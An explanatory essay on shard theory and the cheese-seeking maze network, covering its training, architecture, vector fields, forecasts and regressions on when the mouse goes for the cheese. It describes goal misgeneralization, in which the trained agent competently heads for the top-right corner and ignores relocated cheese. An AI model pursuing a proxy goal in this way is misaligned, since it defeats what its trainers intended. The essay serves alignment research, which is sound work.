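# The cheese-seeking maze network as evidence for shard theory

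## What is a shard, and what would show that a network contains one?

Shard theory is a hypothesis about how learning from reward shapes what an agent does, whether a person or an artificial neural network. According to it, a trained agent's decisions come from many separate influences, called shards, rather than from a single fixed goal. Each shard is active in some situations and weak or absent in others, and was formed by rewards the agent received in similar situations. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who work on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people want), developed the idea in 2022. In 2023 Turner and colleagues looked for shards in a small network that steers a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese, and Turner tentatively concluded that they had found some.

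### Policies, rewards and weights

A policy network is a neural network that takes an observation, such as a picture of a maze, and gives a probability for each possible action. The agent then draws its next action from those probabilities. What the network computes depends on its weights, the numbers that scale the signals between its units. Training changes these weights, starting from random values that produce more or less aimless behaviour.

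In reinforcement learning the changes depend on reward, a number that the training program issues when some event occurs, for instance when the agent reaches a target. The everyday word suggests something that the agent enjoys or hopes for. In the family of algorithms called policy-gradient methods, reward is a term in the formula for the weight update, and the network need never observe it. The simplest version lets the agent act for a whole episode $\tau$, records each observation $s_t$ and action $a_t$, adds up the rewards into a return $R(\tau)$, and moves the weights $\theta$ a small step in the direction

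$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $J$ is its average return, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the episodes the current policy produces. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the weight change that most steeply raises the probability of the action the agent took. A rewarded episode therefore makes its actions more probable when similar observations recur, and a bigger reward has a stronger effect.

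Suppose a policy gives left and right a probability of 50% each at a fork, and the agent goes left and earns a reward of 10. Networks usually produce a score for each action, called a logit, and turn the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If the update acted directly on the scores with a step size of 0.01, it would raise the score for left by 0.01 × 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05 and lower the score for right by the same amount. Left would then have a probability of about 52.5%, and many thousands of such updates can bring it close to 100%.

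Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train the maze network, also uses reward to change weights, but adds two refinements. It compares the return with a running estimate of the expected return, so a fully expected reward changes little, and it limits how far one update can shift the probabilities.

### What shard theorists claim

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) starts from this mechanism and criticises the common description of a reinforcement learner as trying to maximise its reward. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". He imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a trash can. At that moment the network is processing information about the trash, the can and its own movements, so the update strengthens routines such as grabbing whatever a trash detector has found near the centre of view.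 Later the AI may work out that the button exists and what it does. Turner argues that this knowledge doesn't incline it to seize the button, because no earlier update strengthened any computation about seizing buttons. He later wrote, under his online name TurnTrout, that the essay focused on the mechanistic function of the reward signal and on how far the signal might still become a target of the trained agent.

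In a September 2022 essay on human values, Pope and Turner proposed what reward installs in a learner, if not a desire for reward. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, defines values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement events. In a reinforcement event, reward changes the learner in a way that makes the behaviour that led to it more likely. In CHAI's example, someone sees a friend smile and the brain's reward circuitry responds. A process called credit assignment then picks out the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke, and gives them more weight in future. Many such events produce an influence towards friendship that becomes active in friendly company.

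The example is human because the theory began with humans. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, introduced Pope on the show in 2023 and described shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. In a network trained by policy gradients, the update formula performs credit assignment.

Several shards can be active at once, and shard theorists describe them as bidding for control of the agent's next action. A toy model shows what this metaphor might mean. Pope and Turner describe a baby that has tasted sugar in juice and so acquired an influence towards drinking juice in settings like those where it drank juice before. The same baby may have another influence towards playing with adults. In the toy model, each of these shards adds a number to the score of the action it favours. When the bottle is in view, the juice shard adds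 2 to reaching for it, the other shard adds 1 to turning towards the adult, and the baby reaches with a probability of 73%. When the bottle is out of view, the juice shard adds 0 and the probability falls to 27%. The baby's tastes have not changed, but it will seem fickle to anyone who assumes it has one stable ranking of outcomes.

Peli, who wrote a statistical study of the maze network with Turner's help, prefers a parliamentary picture, in which heuristic submodules form coalitions and their voting power varies with context. In an agent that makes plans, a shard would influence the planning. The juice shard, for example, might bring a memory of juice to mind if doing that has led to juice before. By default a shard does no planning of its own, unlike a "subagent", a part of the mind that rationally pursues its own goal. As of late 2022, shard theorists had not taken a position on what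 form a bid takes, how much weight each shard carries, or how the bids combine into one action, so adding them, as the toy model does, is only one possibility.

Shard theorists add several bolder claims to this core, and one can accept some without the rest. They expect most shards to attach to things in the agent's model of the world, such as juice or friends, and few to attach to raw sensations or to reward. They see goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in new situations competently pursues something other than what the trainers meant the reward to teach, as a normal result of training. They expect shards that act strategically across many situations to gain influence over reflex-like shards, partly by keeping the agent away from places that would trigger them, as a person who wants to stay healthy avoids walking past the sweet shop. They think that an agent's final values depend heavily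 on the order of its experiences and fairly little on its architecture, and that trainers could learn to choose rewards that reliably produce the values they want. They also think human values form in this way, to which the psychologist Geoffrey Miller has objected by pointing to how heritable many of those values are.

The maze network bears on the core of shard theory, and on the hope that someone who knows the training rewards could predict the resulting influences. We can learn little from it about heritability or about strategic shards taking over.

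### Three criteria

Pope and Turner published no test for shards. By late 2022 nobody had a procedure for listing a network's shards, and even basic questions, such as how many units make up a shard, had no answer. Anyone looking for one has to work from the definition and the examples. These give three criteria, which I call contextual activation, outcome-directed effect and reinforcement origin.

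Pope and Turner's definition of a shard includes contextual activation, which means that an influence affects the agent's choices more strongly in some situations than in others. Evidence for this would be an influence towards the same thing that gains or loses strength while that thing remains available. A difference in behaviour between two scenes proves little by itself, because every policy reacts to what it observes. An influence that was equally strong everywhere would count against a shard and look more like a standing preference.

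Shard theory also implies that the situations that matter should be those that resemble past occasions of reward. Turner's example is the experiments in which ordinary people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. He attributes their obedience to habits of deference that earlier rewards had strengthened around similar people, and he says that under shard theory it would be surprising if people became especially deferential around chihuahuas. The weak point is that the definition has no rule for deciding which similarities count. For example, two scenes may be alike in the straight-line distance to a target but very different in the number of steps needed to reach it. The definition also leaves open whether a shard must switch off outside its usual contexts or may only weaken.

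The criterion of outcome-directed effect has less support in the definition, which mentions only an influence on decisions and so would include a bare reflex. It comes from Turner's other writing on shards. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the trash-related computations steer the agent into a future where the trash is in the can. *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* asked readers to forecast what the maze work would find, and one option was that the agent has several "contextually activated goals". An influence meets this criterion if it favours whatever actions lead to the result. If the usual path is blocked and another is opened, the influence should switch to favouring the first step along the new path. An influence that kept favouring the old movement would fail.

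Turner's own examples leave it unclear how much of this flexibility a shard needs. One thought he lists as leading to a bite of pizza is the expectation of having fun with friends, which could guide a person through a whole evening of different actions. Another is a rule for biting when the slice is near one's mouth and one is not already chewing. Whether finding a reflex in a network supports the theory depends on whether a rule this simple can grow into a shard. The outcome a network pursues is also hard to identify, because a network that always found cheese in one part of the maze during training might have learned to pursue the cheese, the place, or some visual feature the two shared.

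By definition, a shard's influence must also come from reinforcement. This claim is informative if it means that rewards in particular situations produced the influence, and that other rewards would have produced a different one. It isn't enough that reward shaped the behaviour in some sense, since that is true of everything learned by a network that began with random weights and was trained only on reward. Good evidence would come from training several networks that differ only in where they receive reward, and finding that their influences differ to match. Finding the same influence under very different rewards would count against the claim and suggest that the architecture, or something common to all the training tasks, was responsible. An influence that is strongest in situations resembling the rewarded ones is weaker evidence, because the rewards may not have caused the pattern.

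Turner has also revised his account of how reward shapes a network. His original essay said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he wrote that this isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general, and that reward instead makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. This matters for tracing a shard's origin, because an update changes the weights in the direction that most steeply raises the probability of the rewarded action, which may create a new way of producing the action instead of strengthening the old one. In September 2023 he added that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient training, in which the agent learns a policy without first learning a model of its environment. The maze network was trained with PPO, which is a method of this kind, so the essay applies to it.

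A habit can meet the criteria of contextual activation and reinforcement origin but fail the criterion of outcome-directed effect. Suppose a commuter has driven to work along the same road for years, and one Saturday, on her way to the supermarket, she finds herself turning left towards the office at the usual junction. The pull to turn left is contextual because she feels it at the junction and not in her kitchen, and years of arriving at work on time have reinforced it. But if she has only learned to turn left there, she will feel the same pull when roadworks have made the right-hand road the only way to the office, so the pull isn't directed at getting to the office.

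Suckling in newborns aims at a result and depends on the situation, but it isn't a shard because the baby did not learn it from reward. *Two notions of a goal* gives it as one of very few exceptions to the rule that humans learn their target states, the states they act to bring about, from feedback. The essay also distinguishes between acting towards target states and learning from feedback. People do both at once, but a network whose training has ended only acts. Experiments on a trained network can therefore show a good deal about whether an influence depends on context and aims at an outcome, but showing how the influence arose requires evidence about training.

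### Fitting the theory and favouring it

A finding can meet all three criteria without favouring shard theory over another explanation. For example, a man might often stop at the café on his street and rarely visit an equally good one across town. Being near a café may activate a coffee habit, or he may weigh a constant liking for coffee against a constant dislike of walking. His behaviour fits both accounts. Telling them apart requires a case where they predict different behaviour, such as a café in plain view across a canal but twenty minutes' walk away by the nearest bridge. If he sets out for it more often than for an equally good café that is also twenty minutes away but out of sight, that is evidence against the simple trade-off between coffee and walking.

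Probability theory expresses the same point. For evidence $E$, shard theory $S$ and a rival $R$,

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid R)}.$$

If the finding had a 90% chance under both theories, the last fraction is 1 and the odds between them don't change, however well the finding fits. If its chance was still 90% under shard theory but only 30% under the rival, the odds in favour of shard theory triple.

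Sometimes the data cannot decide between two theories. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) offers an account of human choice with no internal quantity of reward, in which people complete patterns somewhat as a language model continues a text. It does not try to prove that reward-based theories fit the data less well. The case for pattern completion is that it explains at least as much and is simpler. Such an argument can be good, but it depends on a judgement of simplicity that defenders of reward-based theories may not share.

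Before publishing the results, Turner asked readers to divide their credence between the maze network having a single objective that it plans over, having several goals activated by context, and being something weirder than either. The third option matters because evidence against a single objective is not automatically evidence for shards. The network might have a jumble of shallow tricks that aren't aimed at any outcome. Or it might contain subagents, each with a fixed utility function (a rule that assigns every outcome a value) and each active only in certain contexts. One critic complained that nothing in the published texts ruled out such subagents. Turner replied that his hypothesis was informal but that the predictions he had drawn from it were definite enough to grade. He agreed that shard theory more broadly needed more precision, and said this was one reason he had started the maze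 project.

Utility functions have the opposite weakness. A utility function with enough freedom in what it values can be made to match almost any behaviour, so a match alone means little. Peli accepts that some simple and clever utility function might still predict what the mouse does, and treats the dispute as a search for the best systematic approximation of its behaviour. Peli suggests that even if a consistent utility function did fit, it might look so contrived that a description in terms of shards would be shorter and more natural.

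A comparison on these terms needs definite predictions from both sides. Shard theory is still informal, so someone has to choose a value for $P(E \mid S)$, and it is easy to choose a generous one once the result is known. Turner's team tried to guard against this by having its members record their predictions throughout the project.

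## How was the maze network trained, and what does it do when the cheese is moved?

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, to help demonstrate that agents can competently pursue the wrong goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) then studied the finished network under Turner's supervision in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. (Grietzer is the Peli who compared shards to a parliament.) Because the network was trained for the earlier paper, nobody chose its rewards to suit shard theory. But Turner's team picked this network because it misgeneralizes, so the mere fact that the mouse sometimes walks away from the cheese is not evidence for the theory.

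### The task and the training

The game comes from Procgen, OpenAI's collection of video games with randomly generated levels. The program builds each maze from separate cells, removing the walls between them in random order until all the cells are connected. It skips any wall if a route already joins its two sides. The finished maze therefore has no loops, and exactly one direct path joins any two squares.

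Mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares. Smaller mazes sit in the middle of a 25×25 grid, with solid wall filling the rest. The mouse starts at the bottom left of the open part and can move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. The only reward is 10 for reaching the cheese, which also ends the episode. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a version of the game with a yellow line in place of the cheese, in which an episode also ends after 500 steps.

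Procgen normally puts the cheese on a random square. Following an idea from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner, then tested it with the cheese placed at random. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They argue that such a failure requires training varied enough to teach a real skill, here navigating unfamiliar mazes, and a proxy that is correlated with the reward in training but not later. The corner was a perfect proxy because the cheese was always there, so no training episode could have taught the agent to distinguish the two.

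They next made the proxy imperfect by placing the cheese at random within a top-right region, which they enlarged from one network to the next. Networks trained with larger regions found randomly placed cheese more often, but location still influenced them until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues count 15 of these networks, one for each region size from 1×1 to 15×15, and mainly studied the 5×5 network.

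To get the cheese in a large maze during training, the mouse had to reach the top-right region and then find the right square within it. An agent that could only head for the corner would often miss the cheese, as would one that could only find cheese a few steps away. It therefore wouldn't be surprising if training produced one influence towards the top right and another towards visible cheese.

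In mazes of 5×5 squares or fewer, though, the top-right 5×5 region is the whole maze, so the network did get rewards for reaching cheese in all parts of small mazes. The corner's position in the image also varies with maze size. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) removed both features by rebuilding the corner-cheese task with mazes of one fixed size, but the 5×5 network was trained with both.

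Training with PPO covered 100,000 levels and 200 million steps, and each run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The algorithm discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step. The reward of 10 for reaching the cheese was therefore worth about 9.80 from 20 steps away and 9.51 from 50 steps away, so training only slightly favored short routes. By the end, the mouse reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, so unfinished training does not explain its failures when the cheese is moved.

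### From image to action

At every step, the network receives a 64×64 pixel colour image of the whole maze, including the mouse and the cheese. It has no memory of earlier steps, so the same image always gives the same action probabilities. It has about 3.5 million weights.

Most of the processing consists of convolutions. A convolution computes each number in its output from a small window of its input, and it slides the same set of weights across the whole image. Many sets of weights run side by side, and each produces its own grid of numbers, called a channel. The design groups its convolutions into three "IMPALA blocks", named after an earlier reinforcement-learning system. Each block works in this order:

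1. One convolution processes the input.
2. A pooling step keeps the largest value in each small patch, which halves the height and width of the grid.
3. Two residual blocks follow. Each passes its input through two convolutions and adds the result back to the input.

Each of the three blocks has five convolutions, for 15 in all. The grid shrinks from 64×64 to 32×32 in the first block, to 16×16 in the second and to 8×8 in the third. After the third block, a fully connected layer combines information from every part of the image. Two small output layers follow. The policy head scores the actions, and the value head estimates future reward and is used only in training.

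The same design was used for other games, so the policy head has 15 outputs, though the maze has only five actions. Three outputs mean left, three mean right, one means up, one means down and seven mean doing nothing. The probability of an action is the sum of its outputs' probabilities. If all 15 outputs were equally likely, the mouse would stand still 47% of the time, so training had to overcome a strong initial tendency to do nothing.

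Mini and colleagues made all their edits just after the first residual block of the second IMPALA block, about halfway through the network, with eight of the 15 convolutions before it. The output at this point has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Each grid is still a rough map of the maze, but 25 maze squares are mapped to 16 positions in each direction, so one activation covers about one and a half squares each way.

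Convolution limits what these activations can depend on. Each convolution has a window three positions wide, so it moves information only one position in each direction, although pooling makes each later position cover more of the image. By the halfway layer, cheese in a corner of the image can affect only 25 of the 256 activations in a channel, and cheese in the middle about 100. An activation at the top right therefore can't depend on cheese at the bottom left. When the cheese is far from the top-right corner, the network must choose between them in later layers.

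Because the network is convolutional, weights that respond to cheese in the top right will also respond in much the same way to cheese at the bottom left, even if training never put any there. Before the results came out, one forecaster used this argument to predict that the mouse would approach nearby cheese in any part of the maze. If the argument is right, the rewards explain why the network responds to cheese at all, but its architecture explains much of why it does so in new places.

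### Decision squares and vector fields

Reaching the cheese doesn't always show that the mouse was seeking it, because a mouse heading only for the top-right corner will also reach any cheese on its way. Mini and colleagues therefore concentrated on mazes with a decision square, where the path from the start to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The mazes have no loops, so a mouse that takes one branch can reach the target on the other only by turning back.

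Watching single runs gives a poor idea of the policy, because the mouse draws its actions at random. Ulisse Mini proposed a better picture, the vector field. The program puts the mouse on each open square in turn, runs the network once and records the five probabilities. It then draws an arrow on that square with the components

$$x = p(\text{right}) - p(\text{left}), \qquad y = p(\text{up}) - p(\text{down}).$$

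Suppose that at a decision square the cheese is to the left and the corner path leads up. The network gives probabilities of 0.55 for left, 0.35 for up, 0.02 for right, 0.03 for down and 0.05 for doing nothing. The arrow's components are then $x = 0.02 - 0.55 = -0.53$ and $y = 0.35 - 0.03 = 0.32$, so it points left and somewhat upwards. The mouse's next step will probably be towards the cheese, but about one time in three it will be towards the corner.

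Because the network has no memory, the arrow for a square is the same however the mouse got there, so one image shows the mouse's tendencies in every possible run of that maze. Reducing five probabilities to two numbers loses some information. An arrow of length zero may mean that the mouse is certain to stand still, or that it is equally likely to go left and right, so interpreting a short arrow at a fork requires checking the underlying probabilities.

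### What the mouse does in new mazes

Mini and colleagues ran the 5×5 network once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes that had no decision square or had the cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. An earlier count by the same team gave 69.1%.

In the original experiment, the agent trained with the cheese fixed in the corner ignored it when it moved, but the 5×5 network usually reaches cheese in places where large training mazes never had any. When it doesn't, the mouse generally heads up and to the right. In one maze the mouse passed three squares from the cheese and continued to the top-right corner, while in another it went all the way to cheese at the bottom right. The position of the cheese relative to the fork and the corner predicts much of the variation in whether the mouse reaches it.

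The 71.4% comes from one run per maze, so it mixes differences between mazes with luck inside each maze and can't show whether the mouse would make the same choice again. Some arrivals may also be accidents. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that even an agent acting at random usually reached a goal object before time ran out. Vector fields avoid this problem because they show the probabilities at the fork itself, but someone has to inspect them maze by maze or summarize them in another statistic.

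In some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the top-right region, which is a bigger difficulty for describing its behaviour as a choice between two targets. In the maze with random seed 0, which the team often used as an illustration, the mouse often ends up near the right-hand side, far below the top-right region. In a few others the arrows lead to the middle of the top edge. A policy without memory can settle like this if the arrows on two neighbouring squares point at each other, because the mouse then keeps stepping back and forth between them.

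Turner's team had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, so it at first dismissed these cases as exceptions. Shortly before publishing its first results, it concluded that the network had more than two shards. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the mouse sometimes reaches neither place, so some of the 28.6% of runs that missed the cheese also missed the corner, but they don't count how many.

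The correction was honest, but if every unexpected resting place can be explained by adding another shard, the number of shards is no longer a prediction. It would help to know what the extra influences are and where they should appear, but we can't determine this from the resting places alone.

The pull to the top right could be towards the corner as a place, or it could be a tendency to move up and right. Only the first clearly meets the criterion of outcome-directed effect. Langosco and colleagues faced a similar question in CoinRun, another Procgen game, where the training levels always had a coin at the right-hand end beside a wall. When the coin was moved, the agent still ran to the end and usually skipped the coin. To test whether it was aiming for the wall, they made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right.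 This suggests that the policy had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall, although the value head gave its highest estimate just before the wall. Langosco and colleagues don't describe a comparable test in the maze, and they say that for their purposes it is enough to show that some plausible proxy exists.

They did propose a formal way to tell whether behaviour is aimed at something. It compares two explanations of a path $\tau$ through the environment. An "agent" pursues some reward function $R$, and a "device" follows some fixed rule $d$ without pursuing anything. Averaging over all the candidates of each kind gives

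$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ is the prior weight of each candidate. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new setting is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average greater than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

They tried this on a plain 20×20 grid, using artificial paths that copied what the corner-trained mouse did in the maze. A path to the old goal square from a random start was about eight million times more probable under the agent explanation. A path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route was about twenty times more probable under the device explanation. The method therefore separates the two kinds of failure, but the devices in this test were very simple and could observe only what lay directly in front of them. A network that had learned a good move for every position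 without representing any goal would probably be classified as an agent. Neither paper applied the calculation to the 5×5 network, so the claim that the mouse pursues goals has to rest on other evidence.

### What forecasters expected

In March 2023, shortly before the first results came out, TurnTrout published the questionnaire that offered readers a choice between a single goal, several contextual goals and something weirder. It also asked how the mouse would behave and what else the team would find inside the 5×5 network. Four people publicly gave at least some figures for the three options. The table shows these figures and the same people's answers on whether the team would conclude that the policy combines at least two sub-policies, one for the cheese and one for the corner.

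| Forecaster | Single goal | Several contextual goals | Something weirder | Team concludes at least two sub-policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5% | no figure | 99% | no figure |
| Second | 10% | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| Third | 10% | 20% | 70% | 60% |
| Fourth | 80% | 15% | 5% | 85% |

Only the second forecaster thought contextual goals were the most likely answer. This gives some support to Turner's view that the hypothesis was not obvious in advance, though four volunteers are a tiny sample. A fifth person, who had already talked to the team about its results, leaned towards several goals but gave no numbers.

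The fourth row shows a problem with the question. This forecaster gave 80% to a single goal and 85% to the team finding two sub-policies, which implies at least a 65% chance of both. Both could be true if, for instance, two sub-policies can carry out a single goal. But then finding two sub-policies would not be evidence against a single goal, and the questionnaire included no test to settle which description was right. The first forecaster said that the probability of several contextual goals "depends on your definition" and, when asked what the team would conclude, replied in effect that it could conclude whatever it wanted.

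The forecasts of behaviour were easier to check. Several people expected the mouse to head for the top right unless the cheese was close, which is roughly right. One doubted that it would reach cheese in the two quadrants off the main diagonal more than 30% of the time. Another thought it would get stuck somewhere between the top-right region and the cheese. This resembles the cases where the mouse settles at neither, although nobody has shown that competing pulls cause those cases.

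A commenter asked whether the team had also written down what it expected if its assumptions were false. Without such a record, researchers can blame a failed prediction on a minor assumption and keep their favourite theory. TurnTrout promised to post the team's own answers in a later retrospective, which would help outsiders judge whether this had happened.

Some of the most useful questions have no answer in the paper by Mini and colleagues. One was whether a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the activations, could recover the cheese's coordinates halfway through the network with more than 70% accuracy. Another was whether further training, with less than a tenth of the original computation, could easily turn the network into a pure cheese-seeker. Forecasts of the probability that it could ranged from 0.001% to 85%. Success would suggest that the network already had a general ability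 to find cheese and needed only a different balance between the influences on its behavior.

A third group of questions compared the two output layers by how often the policy's most probable action leads to the square that the value head rates highest. One forecaster gave an 85% probability that the two would agree at least three-quarters of the time at decision squares, and another gave 20%. Frequent disagreement would mean that the mouse often does not seek the reward its network predicts, as happened when the CoinRun agent ran through the wall.

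## What decides whether the mouse goes for the cheese?

In the 5,239 mazes with decision squares, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. The odds might be the same in every maze, but the criterion of contextual activation requires them to change with the situation. Mini and colleagues tested whether they do by trying to predict from each maze's layout whether the mouse would reach the cheese.

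### Predicting the choice from the layout

After watching videos of the mouse, the team suspected that it took the cheese more often when the cheese was nearby, and when the cheese or the decision square was close to the top right. "Close" could mean a short path distance or a short visual distance, and "top right" could mean the last square or the whole 5×5 region. The team measured every combination, which gave ten features. They also included an eleventh, the visual distance from the cheese to the bottom-left corner of the full 25×25 grid.

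They fed these features into a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no result. It assumes that

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese and the $x$'s are the features. The left-hand side, called the log-odds, is 0 when $p$ is 50% and about 1.1 when it is 75%. A fitting program chooses the intercept $b_0$ and the coefficients $b_1, \dots, b_k$ that best match the recorded runs. A negative coefficient on a distance means that the mouse reaches the cheese less often as that distance grows. The team also used an $\ell_1$ penalty, which charges the program for the total size of the coefficients and often sets weak ones to exactly zero.

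For each test they fitted the regression to a random 80% of the mazes and predicted the results in the other 20%, then averaged over many such splits. Someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. Taken singly, five of the eleven features did no better than that. These were the distance from the bottom-left corner and all four distances between the decision square and the top right. The other six did better:

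| Feature | Accuracy alone | Coefficient with all six | Coefficient with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right 5×5, visual | 77.5% | 0.282 | – |
| Cheese to top-right square, visual | 77.3% | −2.522 | −1.405 |
| Decision square to cheese, visual | 76.1% | −0.523 | −0.516 |
| Decision square to cheese, path | 75.4% | −1.200 | −0.577 |
| Cheese to top-right 5×5, path | 73.5% | −0.003 | – |
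| Cheese to top-right square, path | 73.2% | 1.142 | – |

Together the six features gave an accuracy of 84.1% (intercept 1.418). The three that the team considered trustworthy gave 82.4% (intercept 1.355), reducing the share of wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%. Some of the remaining errors are due to chance, since the team ran the mouse only once per maze. If the mouse has a 60% chance of reaching the cheese in a maze, no prediction of a single run there can be more than 60% reliable.

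The team must have rescaled the distances, because if the coefficients were per square, moving the cheese ten squares away from the corner would cut the odds of reaching it by a factor of more than a million. They presumably rescaled in the usual way, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it (a typical amount of variation between mazes). If so, the mouse has a 79% chance of reaching the cheese when all three distances are average. That chance drops to 49% if the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the top-right square, to 69% if the path from the decision square to the cheese is one standard deviation longer, or to 70% if the visual distance is one standard deviation greater.

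These figures rule out the idea that the mouse has the same chance of going for the cheese in every maze. They come from a different set of runs than the figures in the team's first post, where the mouse reached the cheese in 69.1% of mazes and four features predicted whether it would with 83.3% accuracy. Three of those features also appear above. In the first post, Mini and colleagues reported coefficients of −2.786 for the cheese's visual distance from the corner, −1.084 for the length of the path from the decision square to the cheese, and −0.623 for the visual distance between those two. The fourth feature, the visual distance from the decision square to the top-right 5×5 region, had a coefficient of +1.326.

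Removing features one at a time gives a rough idea of how much each contributes. Accuracy falls from 82.4% to 75.9% without the cheese's distance from the corner, but only to 81.9% without the path distance to the cheese and to 81.7% without the visual distance. A small fall doesn't prove that a feature has little influence. Accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses 50%, so removing a feature could leave it unchanged even if that feature lowers the chance of reaching the cheese from 90% to 60% in some mazes. And when two features carry nearly the same information, removing one may barely reduce accuracy because the other can mostly replace it.

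### Two distances that are hard to separate

Cheese that is far from the decision square in a straight line is usually also many steps away from it. Across the mazes with decision squares, the two distances have a correlation of 0.886. A commenter on the first post warned that when variables are strongly correlated, even the sign of a coefficient can be misleading.

The problem is called multicollinearity. Suppose someone predicts people's heights from the lengths of their left and right feet. Either foot works well alone, but a regression on both has almost no way to tell which one matters, because the two hardly ever differ. It might give all the weight to the left foot, or a large positive weight to the left and a negative one to the right, and predict about equally well. The usual measure of the problem is the variance inflation factor,

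$$\text{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1-R_j^2},$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of the variation in feature $j$ that the other features can predict. With only two related features, a correlation of 0.886 gives 1/(1 − 0.785), or about 4.65. The team's values for the two distances to the cheese were 4.64 and 4.66, above the level of 4 that it took as a warning sign. The margins of error on these coefficients are therefore a little over twice as wide as they would be if the features were unrelated. The cheese's visual distance from the top-right square had a value of only 1.05, so the regression can estimate its effect separately from the other two.

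In response to the warning, the team consulted a statistician, who knew of no easy and fully rigorous method for the case but suggested adding and removing features to see whether accuracy changed or coefficients switched sign. Mini and colleagues found that only the three chosen features never switched sign over 2,000 random splits. They then ran regressions on 200 random subsets of the features, and the coefficients for the two distances to the cheese stayed negative throughout. In a reply that the commenter found reassuring, the team said that the cheese's distance from the corner had switched sign a few times, but the later paper reports no switches for any of the three features. The discrepancy probably matters little, since the six features include two nearly identical versions of that distance, each with a variance inflation factor of about 108.

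The paper's table of coefficients for all six features appears to be missing a minus sign. It gives +0.523 for the visual distance from the decision square to the cheese, while the team's earlier write-up of the same regression gives −0.523. A positive value would also contradict the paper's own statement about signs.

Stable signs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the random splits all draw on the same 5,239 mazes and any accidental pattern in those mazes will keep recurring. Fresh data is a better test. When the team ran the mouse through a second batch of 10,000 mazes, most of the results held, but leaving out the visual distance to the cheese no longer reduced accuracy. In the first batch, it had reduced accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 of the 5,239 mazes.

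### How solid is the visual-distance effect?

Much of the interest in the maze statistics comes from this feature. An agent that only aimed to reach the cheese quickly would respond to how many steps away it was, not how close it looked. Cheese can look close but take many steps to reach, like a café across a canal. If the mouse is drawn to cheese that merely looks close, the attraction depends on something that doesn't affect how quickly the mouse can get the reward.

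Turner expected this result. Before the project began, he proposed only one experiment on the mouse's behaviour, which was to test whether visual distance mattered after controlling for path distance. Mini and colleagues write that they predicted the effect "using shard theory reasoning". In training, the mouse mostly earned its reward by moving to cheese that was close in both senses, so either kind of closeness might come to activate the cheese-seeking influence. The successful prediction counts in the theory's favour, although the team made it privately.

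The data for other networks are less encouraging. Mini and colleagues repeated the three-feature regression for the networks with $n$ from 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. They left out the networks with $n = 1$ and $n = 2$, which did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region.

| Cheese region in training | Decision square to cheese, path | Decision square to cheese, visual | Cheese to top-right square, visual |
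|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −0.681 | 0.000 | −1.935 |
| 4×4 | −0.276 | −0.476 | −1.438 |
| 5×5 | −0.348 | −0.745 | −1.278 |
| 6×6 | −1.606 | −0.324 | −1.361 |
| 7×7 | −1.087 | −0.208 | −1.670 |
| 8×8 | −0.759 | −0.606 | −1.833 |
| 9×9 | −0.933 | −0.112 | −1.943 |
| 10×10 | −1.051 | −0.040 | −2.075 |
| 11×11 | −1.102 | 0.000 | −1.212 |
| 12×12 | −0.860 | 0.000 | −1.732 |
| 13×13 | −1.002 | −0.045 | −2.286 |
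| 14×14 | −0.743 | 0.150 | −1.394 |
| 15×15 | −0.663 | −0.402 | −1.726 |

Path distance to the cheese and the cheese's distance from the corner have negative coefficients in all 13 networks. The coefficient for visual distance to the cheese is zero in three networks, positive in one and very close to zero in two more. It is most negative in the 5×5 network, which is the one the team studied, so that network is not typical in this respect. The paper describes its findings as mostly consistent across networks, but this overstates the consistency of the visual distance result.

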